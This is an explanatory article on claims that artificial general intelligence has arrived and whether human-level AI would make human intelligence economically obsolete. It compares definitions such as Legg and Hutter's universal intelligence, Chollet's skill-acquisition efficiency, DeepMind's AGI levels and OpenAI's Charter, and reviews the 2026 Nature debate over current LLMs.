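# Claims of artificial general intelligence, and whether human-level AI would make human intelligence economically obsolete

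## The obsolescence argument and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual work, although researchers and companies define it differently. Several companies say their goal is to build one. Many people conclude that once machines can think as well as people, and their owners can copy them cheaply, nobody will pay much for human thinking. This obsolescence argument has three premises.

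1. The capability premise: AI systems will match or exceed people across economically valuable intellectual work.
2. The cost premise: they will do so for less than a person can live on, and in any number of copies.
3. The no-remaining-work premise: no large body of paid work will remain that only people can do, or that buyers want people to do.

The conclusion is that the market value of human intelligence will fall towards zero. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe the underlying idea as a shift from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck on total output to one in which intelligence becomes "easily reproducible and abundant".

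The capability premise rests partly on the view that thinking is a physical process. At a 2017 conference on the economics of AI, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described the brain as a computer "made of meat" and said that "there is no magic there" (quoted by Agrawal and colleagues). If this view is right, engineers can in principle build another machine that thinks, but it remains open when they will do so and whether any present method will work.

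Under the cost premise, the capable machine competes with human workers on price. If software does an hour of a translator's work for two dollars, a client has no reason to pay a human more, so the machine's cost limits the translator's wage. This limit holds only if there are enough machines. If there were only ten translation machines in the world, most translators would keep their customers. But a trained AI model is a file, and each further copy needs only chips and electricity to run, whereas every additional human translator needs years of schooling.

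Even then, the translator might find other work, as farm workers did when tractors replaced them. The argument therefore depends on the premise that no work remains for people. This premise covers desk work, manual work and care, as well as jobs that a machine could do but customers would rather have a person do.

### Four meanings of "economically obsolete"

Herbert Simon, an American economist and one of the founders of AI research, compared workers with horses in his book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). When engines took over the horses' work, the number of horses soon fell as well. As Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains, Simon thought that the comparison broke down at this point: the supply of horses depends on the market for them, and the supply of people need not. People whose work had lost its value would still be there. "Obsolete"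 could then mean any of four things:

- The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, falls towards zero.
- Wages fall below what a person needs to live.
- People no longer have paid jobs.
- People lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed.

Wages can rise while the labour share falls. Suppose a small economy has 1,000 workers and a yearly output of $100 million. The workers receive $60 million of this, or $60,000 each, so the labour share is 60%. Machines then raise output a hundredfold, to $10 billion, while total wages rise to $300 million and prices stay the same. Each worker now earns $300,000, five times as much as before, but the labour share has dropped to 3%. The owners' income has grown from $40 million to $9.7 billion. If wages keep growing but output keeps growing faster, the labour share will continue to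 fall towards zero.

The economist Pascual Restrepo has modelled an economy with AGI in which, as Agrawal and colleagues summarise it, labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. Wages in his model may converge to the cost of the computing power that replicates a person's abilities. If that computing power is expensive, wages could still be comfortable, so a labour share near zero does not necessarily mean that workers will be poor.

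Paid jobs could also disappear without hardship if people had another source of income. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this, since most would probably rather spend their time on something other than their present jobs. He saw difficulty in moving to an economy that could work that way.

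Bargaining power depends on what would stop if people withdrew their work, and the labour share is a poor guide to that. The engineers who keep a country's power stations running receive a tiny part of national income but could bring the economy to a halt. A population whose work nobody needed might live well on dividends or public payments, but it could not disrupt anything by refusing to work.

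### How developers build and test current systems

The AI systems in the current debate are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict text.

In this first stage, pretraining, the developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

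Grammar and knowledge of the world both help a network lower the penalty. For example, a network whose parameters encode the boiling point of water will better predict a sentence about it. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that has mastered it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. He sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in an LLM, whereas a person with brain damage may lose the ability to speak and still do mathematics or play chess.

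Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human judgements of quality, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers can apply the method most directly where a computer can check the result, as in coding and much of mathematics, but much paid work has no such check.

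An agent is a model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it the task, carries out each action it selects, such as a web search or a change to a file, and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Agents matter to the obsolescence argument because most jobs consist of long series of actions, and a system that can only answer questions leaves the rest of the work to a person.

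Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A high score is direct evidence that a system performs well on those tasks, but how well it predicts performance in an occupation depends on how closely the tasks resemble the job. The tasks that are easiest to score are not a random sample of paid work.

Scores also hide uneven capability, often called "jaggedness". A system can surpass experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. In 2024, chatbots that could write working programs miscounted the letters in the word "strawberry", partly because a model receives tokens rather than individual letters. Some weaknesses take longer to find. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, points to the board game Go, in which the program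 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Seven years later, researchers showed that an amateur with modest computing skill could reliably defeat the best programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. Go programs are specialised systems, not LLMs, but LLMs can also have weaknesses that testing misses. An employer who wants to replace a person therefore needs a system that can handle even the parts of the job it does worst, or must keep somebody on to do them.

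### Simon's forecast and Good's "last invention"

People expected machines to do all human work long before LLMs. In a 1957 lecture written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He added that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. According to Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), the two men expected extreme changes within about ten years. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years they would be capable of any work a man can do.

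The machines did not appear by the predicted deadlines. According to a review of early AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016), part of the optimism may have come from a belief that learning how the human mind works would be fairly easy.

Simon held the capability premise in about as strong a form as anyone has, and he still rejected the conclusion. His reason in 1960 was comparative advantage, which means giving up less other output than anyone else to do a task. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes his example. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, an hour of computer time replaces a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred hours of dictation. A firm will therefore use its computers for bookkeeping and employ fewer bookkeepers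 and more stenographers, although the computers are better at both jobs. The example assumes that computer time is scarce. A firm that could get all the computer time it wanted at almost no cost would have no reason to ration it, and the cost premise describes a world close to that.

In the 1965 book Simon added a model in which technical progress raises wages as long as the interest rate stays constant. The historian and economist Robert Heilbroner was not persuaded, and Simon answered him in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966. Simon conceded that workers had left agriculture and manufacturing, but he argued that they had not left the labour market, since American unemployment was below 4% and falling after half a century of rapid technical advance. He projected average incomes of $14,000 for 1986, $28,000 for 2006 and $112,000 for 2046, a doubling every twenty years, and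 was confident that people would think of ways to spend the money. His unemployment figures are good evidence about machines that do part of human work, but they provide little evidence about machines that can do all of it, because no such machines had existed by 1966.

The mathematician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one again. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence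 far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

People often quote that sentence without its ending. Vinge's *The coming technological singularity* (1993) includes the ending, Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. His argument suggests how the capability premise could come true, since a machine that became good enough at designing machines might soon overtake people at the other kinds of intellectual work.

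### From a book title to a company goal

After such forecasts failed, researchers became wary of the subject. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a slump in funding and confidence, anyone who talked about building real thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase". The phrase "artificial general intelligence" dates from that decade. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used it in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. He already had in mind systems that could replace human brains in running a factory or planning a battle.

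The phrase spread through a second, independent coinage. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The existing term "strong AI" didn't suit the editors because it implied that all other AI was weak, and because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel had reservations about the new term too, because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general". He dates the book to 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007. In the same decade, according to Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence*, general-purpose AI became less taboo among researchers, though it was still far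 from popular.

Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google. Its head, Demis Hassabis, speaks of "solving intelligence" in order to "solve everything else". OpenAI also adopted AGI as its goal, and in September 2026 it said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent with its new model, Astra. Over this period, as Musser describes, the meaning of the term changed. Its originators treated generality and level of ability separately. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" for a system that is both general and superhuman.

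### Where AI researchers and economists disagree

AI researchers argue most about the capability premise. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, because LLMs could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. One can accept this claim about generality and still doubt that the systems are good enough to replace paid workers. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, denies even that they are general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading, whereas present models consume the entire internet. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. That may be a reason not to call Astra an AGI, but it is less reassuring for workers, since a machine that can do an expert's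 work faster is already competing with the expert.

Economists mostly dispute the premise that no work would remain for humans. The organisers of a 2025 Stanford conference, whose papers Agrawal and colleagues introduce, told participants to assume that AI on a par with "a country of geniuses in a data center" exists and to work out the consequences. The participants reached different conclusions. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Ben Jones finds that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation however much machine intelligence was available. Frey likewise argues that the weakest step limits discovery, and he expects human work to move to the weak steps, where unwritten practical know-how matters. He adds that AGI would have to outperform people who are using AGI, which is harder than outperforming people alone.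 *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, reports that most economists believe automation promises higher incomes. It treats the question of who would receive those incomes separately.

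## What "matching human intelligence" can mean

The capability premise compares machines with people, but people differ, and the comparison can be made on many kinds of task. Suppose an AI system drafts better contracts than the median lawyer, but needed far more reading than any law student to learn how, and cannot carry a file to court. Whether it matches human intelligence depends on which of these facts count. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

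In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used rival definitions of AGI to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based solely on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a ranking of a system's range of capabilities, its results on human psychological tests or how efficiently it learns. It was undecided under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, so another judge might reach different verdicts on some of them.

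### Achieving goals in many environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", later looked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for a definition that did not mention people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took intelligence to be an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned the phrase into a formula:

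Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A program can be an agent, and so can a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one environment, and guessing how two coins will land is another.
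- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no short description.
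- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ is the agent's score.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that favour simple explanations to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. The objection matters because the weights can change which of two agents ranks higher, and most paid work takes place in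 environments that are far from simple.

Under the formula, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score lower than a crude program that records which action was rewarded after each observation. Deep Blue collects a very high reward at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe. The crude program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

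Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K requires finding the shortest program that produces a given output, but some candidate programs run forever, and there is no general method for determining which ones will stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. One can estimate the score by testing an agent on a sample of randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Even a good estimate would leave "human-level" undefined, because the formula sets no threshold for it. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, but they suspected that the score might not be very high compared with those of some learning programs, since much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from the human senses.

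### Learning new skills efficiently

The AI researcher François Chollet separates intelligence from skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". A system that can already do a task when it leaves the workshop has skill, but its developers did the learning. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

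I = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator puts on solving it.
- C is a possible course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum leaves out courses of training that fail, so an unreliable learner loses points.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system still has to work out after one allows for its starting knowledge and the simplest solution to the training examples.
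- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contained before training.
- E is experience, the relevant and new information that it received during training, measured on the same scale.

Generalisation can be difficult because the shortest summary of past examples may leave out information that a later case needs. For example, a learner is told that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true above zero". If −0.1 then turns out to be "true", that rule fails, but a learner that had kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

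Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.6, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other needs 0.4. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the first system and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the second. The first counts as twice as intelligent, although the two now perform equally well. Joscha Bach's complaint that present models consume the entire internet is about the experience in this denominator.

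Chollet considers a comparison between a machine and people fair only if both can learn the same tasks, start from similar prior knowledge and reach the same level of skill. One then compares how much experience each needed. Chollet, like Legg and Hutter, defines his measure using program lengths that cannot be computed, so tests can only approximate it. He designed the ARC puzzles as one such test, and they later grew into the ARC-AGI benchmarks.

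A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence. An employer might have a more practical doubt, because a firm pays for skill however the worker acquired it. A machine that needed ten thousand times more practice than a person can still take the job if its developers have already paid for that practice. Learning efficiency becomes valuable when the job changes or when few examples of the work exist. Chollet's measure leaves out computing power and energy, though he lists them as possible additions, so a system could rank as highly intelligent but be too expensive to use.

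### Breadth and level of performance

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rate a system on how many kinds of task it can do and on how well it does them compared with people. The group worked at Google DeepMind and included Legg. Their levels and examples, as of September 2023, were:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
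| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

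A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. These must include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability makes a system more general, but AGI does not require it. The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so testers would compare a system's English writing only with that of literate, fluent English speakers. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks is enough, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too.

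They also require only that a system be able to do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Otherwise a law against machine-written prescriptions could prevent a system from counting as an AGI.

Other definitions fall at different points on this scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 claim that AGI was already here corresponds to Emerging AGI. Legg's older definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, corresponds to Competent AGI. OpenAI's definition, which is about replacing labour, comes closest to Exceptional AGI. Two people who agree about a system's abilities could therefore differ by three levels on what they mean by "AGI".

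*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more definite human standard, requiring an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper adapts its test from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from more than a century of test results. The test covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the score, and a system must score 100% to count as AGI. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2% each.

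| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
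| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but both models scored zero on storing long-term memories. Because the score is a sum, a system could reach 90% without that ability. It would still be a poor employee, since it would forget each day's instructions by the next morning. A score of 90% therefore does not mean a system could do 90% of jobs.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, another Google DeepMind proposal, avoid a single total. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

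- perception
- generation of speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The people in the sample do the same tasks with the same tools. A system that scores below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties could match almost anyone in the sample.

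The comparison group makes a large difference. A system that reasons better than half of all adults with a secondary education may still reason worse than nearly every actuary. Competent AGI is set at the 50th percentile of people who have the relevant skill, which is a much higher standard when the skill takes years to acquire.

Legg has also helped to define a lower threshold, "minimal AGI". In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) apply the term to an AI that is at least as competent as the average person and at least as good at coordinating with others, but doesn't exceed the best person at every task. Its coordination must also stay below the level at which adding more AI agents to a group would keep raising output per agent. The paper measures competence by the harmonic mean of skill scores, which a weak skill pulls down sharply. In its example, a specialist who scores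 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A machine that scored 2 at both would have a competence of 2, higher than that of any person in the example working alone, although any of the coders would be far better at coding. If the machine also coordinated as well as the average person, it would be a minimal AGI.

### Doing paid work

The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress is measured by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs on one of Nilsson's lecture slides include financial examiner, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so desk work alone is not enough. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of AI, describes the test as more demanding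 than the "robot college student test", in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes and earns a degree.

OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify how to measure "most". A system that could do the jobs of 60% of workers might cover only 40% of wages if those jobs were badly paid, so it would meet the definition by number of workers but not by pay. Morris and colleagues like the focus on results but point out that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price. They also read the definition as implying that a system must be deployed, since one that nobody uses produces no economic value.

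The AI researcher Julian Togelius objects to defining AGI in economic terms at all. In *On the "economic definition" of AGI* (2024), he argues that once a machine outperforms people at some kind of work, that work loses its economic value and people move to something else. A thousand years ago, nobody could have foreseen rheumatologists or software developers. He finds it preposterous to claim that a technology would beat people even at work they invent in response to it. Economic value also depends on the period. An LLM sent to the distant past with a computer and a large battery could give advice but not milk a cow, and a farming economy can support only a few advisers.

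Fixing the list of jobs at a date partly answers this objection. "Most of the work that people did for pay in 2025" is a stable target, and a machine either can or cannot do that work. But success would not show whether the machine could do jobs that appear later, which is Togelius's concern.

A better reply is that the machines in his examples could not learn. Tractors took over ploughing, but nobody could train a tractor to do accounts, so people kept doing them. If a system learned unfamiliar tasks as readily as a person does, it could also learn the jobs that people invented in response to it. Togelius's historical pattern is therefore good evidence about specialised machines but weak evidence about a system that met Chollet's standard across human work. His argument does show that an economic definition must include a requirement for learning if it is to have implications for future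 work. Customers might also want people to do some new jobs, however well machines could do them. That would preserve those jobs, but it would not show that people were more capable.

### AGI as a contract term

For several years one definition of AGI also had legal consequences. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI, so a declaration that AGI had arrived could have ended Microsoft's rights to later models. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit.

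Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A narrow product with many customers and no competitors could pass such a test, and a system as capable as any person could fail it if competition drove its price down to its cost. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman had proposed a smaller profit test, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked its use of a long, realistic task but thought it narrower than OpenAI's definition, and warned that a system pursuing only profit might cause harm.

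Under a revised agreement of October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts had to verify the declaration. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Aguilera Briones argues that a company's definition is less fit to serve as a public standard if the company profits from a particular verdict, though this does not make the definition false.

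### Four hard cases

Four imaginary systems show how the definitions differ. The first can do all desk work but nothing physical. The second matches the median person at everything but no expert at anything. The third matches experts in every field but costs a hundred times as much as they do. The fourth is a collection of specialised programs with no general system among them. Applying each definition as worded gives the following results.

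| Definition | All desk work, nothing physical | Median person, not experts | Experts' level at 100 times their cost | Specialised systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | No pass mark | No pass mark; human score unknown | No pass mark; cost ignored | Each scores low alone |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Depends on how it learned | Depends on how it learned | Depends on how it learned; computing cost ignored | Low if developers built in the skills |
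| Levels of AGI | Competent AGI or higher, if it can learn new tasks | Competent at common skills only | Expert AGI or higher; cost ignored | Narrow AI |
| Ten-domain score | Probably near 100% | Below 100% if the median person is not well educated | Probably near 100%; cost ignored | Each fails alone |
| Minimal AGI | Passes if only mental tasks count | Passes | Passes unless it beats everyone at everything; cost separate | Fails, since no single agent is general |
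| Employment test | Fails on manual jobs | Passes for jobs that need no special training | Passes; cost ignored | Passes if together they cover the jobs |
| OpenAI Charter | Passes if desk work is most valuable work | Fails, since it does not outperform workers | Unclear: it only matches experts, and the wording omits price | Passes if they are autonomous and cover most work |

Whether the system that does only desk work counts as AGI under the Charter depends on whether OpenAI meant to include physical work. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not. The capability premise concerns only intellectual work, so an AI that can't do physical work could still make it true.

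How the collection of specialists scores depends on where one draws the boundary of a system. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, a program that passed each problem to the right specialist would turn the whole collection into one agent. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend testing a system as a whole, including its built-in tools and any other models it calls on, because developers often do not disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They accept that this is odd, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. The boundary hardly matters to workers. If ten programs together do everything in an accounts office, the clerks lose their jobs whether or not any one program is general. The clerks would be safer if new kinds of problems kept arriving that none of the ten could learn to handle.

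### Which definitions would support the capability premise

The employment test would support the premise most directly. A set of machines that passed it in full could do every human job, including manual ones, which is more than the premise requires. The Charter's definition and Expert or Exceptional AGI would support the premise for most work. Competent AGI gives weaker support, since half of skilled workers might still be better than the machine at any given task. All of these definitions except the employment test contain the word "most", and the tasks they leave out could keep many people employed.

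If a system matched people on Chollet's measure across the whole range of human work, and reached the skill of human experts as he requires, that would support the premise. Developers could then train it for any intellectual job, including jobs that do not exist yet. A high score on a narrower range of tasks, such as a set of puzzles, would not show whether they could.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure human-level rather than "economy-level" AI and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system that scored 100% would resemble a capable graduate on the first day of work, who has no trade but can learn one. A high test score is fairly good evidence that a person can learn a job, but it is weaker evidence for a machine. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, explains in a chapter for the OECD that designers of human tests assume everyone who takes them shares the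 basic features of human intelligence. For example, law examiners don't check whether a candidate can remember a client's name the next day, because they can assume that anyone who passes the exam can. Davis adds that new technology often changes the whole process instead of doing what people did, so human-level ability may be the wrong thing to measure. Burnell and colleagues also want developers to test a system on the actual work before they deploy it.

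Minimal AGI would not support the premise, because employers hire specialists for their best skills, and a machine can beat the average person while remaining far worse than specialists at those skills. A high universal intelligence score would not support it either, unless somebody first worked out what score a competent accountant or engineer would get.

None of these definitions limits cost, so a system could meet any of them and still be too expensive to replace anyone. Some surveys do include cost in the definition. Aguilera Briones reports that they have AI researchers estimate when unaided machines will accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would satisfy the capability premise and nearly satisfy the cost premise, which requires them to cost less than a person can live on, rather than just less than today's workers.

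## Claims that AGI has arrived

Researchers reported signs of general intelligence in LLMs well before 2026. In "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, explicitly made this claim about OpenAI's GPT-4. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, they showed that the model could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Their word "sparks" was cautious, but later that year Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI was already here.

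The next claims came in 2025 with OpenAI's o3, which was trained through reinforcement learning to search the web and use other tools while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Other people cannot check that standard. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at a business school, called o3 a "jagged AGI". The claims made in 2026 included more evidence, but only some defined AGI.

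### The argument in Nature

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that it does. Two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, all university researchers, wrote it as a comment for the journal Nature, which had invited it, according to Johnson at the University of California. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

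1. Individual people have general intelligence, so a machine should have to meet only the standard that we apply to a person.
2. No person can do everything. A fine physicist may be unable to read music or speak a second language, so gaps do not disqualify a machine.
3. General intelligence does not require perfection, and it does not require abilities beyond the human range.
4. We judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
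5. Present LLMs behave in ways that would convince us if a person did the same.

The four researchers conclude that present LLMs have general intelligence. To support the fifth premise, they sort the evidence into tiers, as Johnson describes. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They find that the best LLMs meet both. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which they do not require because few people ever make one.

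The second premise matters more than it seems to. A physicist who cannot read music could take lessons, and we call the physicist generally intelligent partly because we expect the lessons would work. If an LLM lacks a skill, its user often cannot teach it the skill in any lasting way. Equally long lists of missing skills can therefore mean different things for a person and an LLM. Chen and colleagues discuss how much data LLMs need, but that does not settle whether a finished system can go on learning.

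*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four researchers switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. A system might be generally intelligent in the loose sense we apply to people and still fall short of what engineers and investors have meant by AGI.

### The reply, and what the dispute turns on

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, answered with a short letter in Nature and a longer essay. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* accuses Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. It says AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and cites Legg and Hutter's definition as an example. That is a fair account of what the early researchers cared about. But Legg and Hutter set no threshold for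 human-level intelligence, so nobody can show from their definition alone that today's systems fall short of it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' objection to benchmarks is stronger. Developers can train a model on material that closely resembles a test, and the model may then do much worse on slightly different problems. They cite medical studies in which models still answered correctly after experimenters removed essential information from the questions, which suggests that the models were not using that information. Small changes to the questions also made the models' answers unstable. The Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, has this weakness too. The chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it by fooling inexpert judges with conversational tricks.

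They also cite economic evidence, which is less convincing. Two of the studies date from 2023, before any of the disputed systems existed. Another is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast, so it cannot show what AI systems can do now. The finding that only a minority of firms report worthwhile returns is more direct, but firms can also get poor returns from a capable system they have not yet learned to use.

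Finally, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. In a more recent comparison, LLMs and human evaluators rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident ratings. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this as evidence about hidden processes, but the overconfidence was visible in the answers, so it should count against the models even for someone who judges intelligence by behaviour alone.

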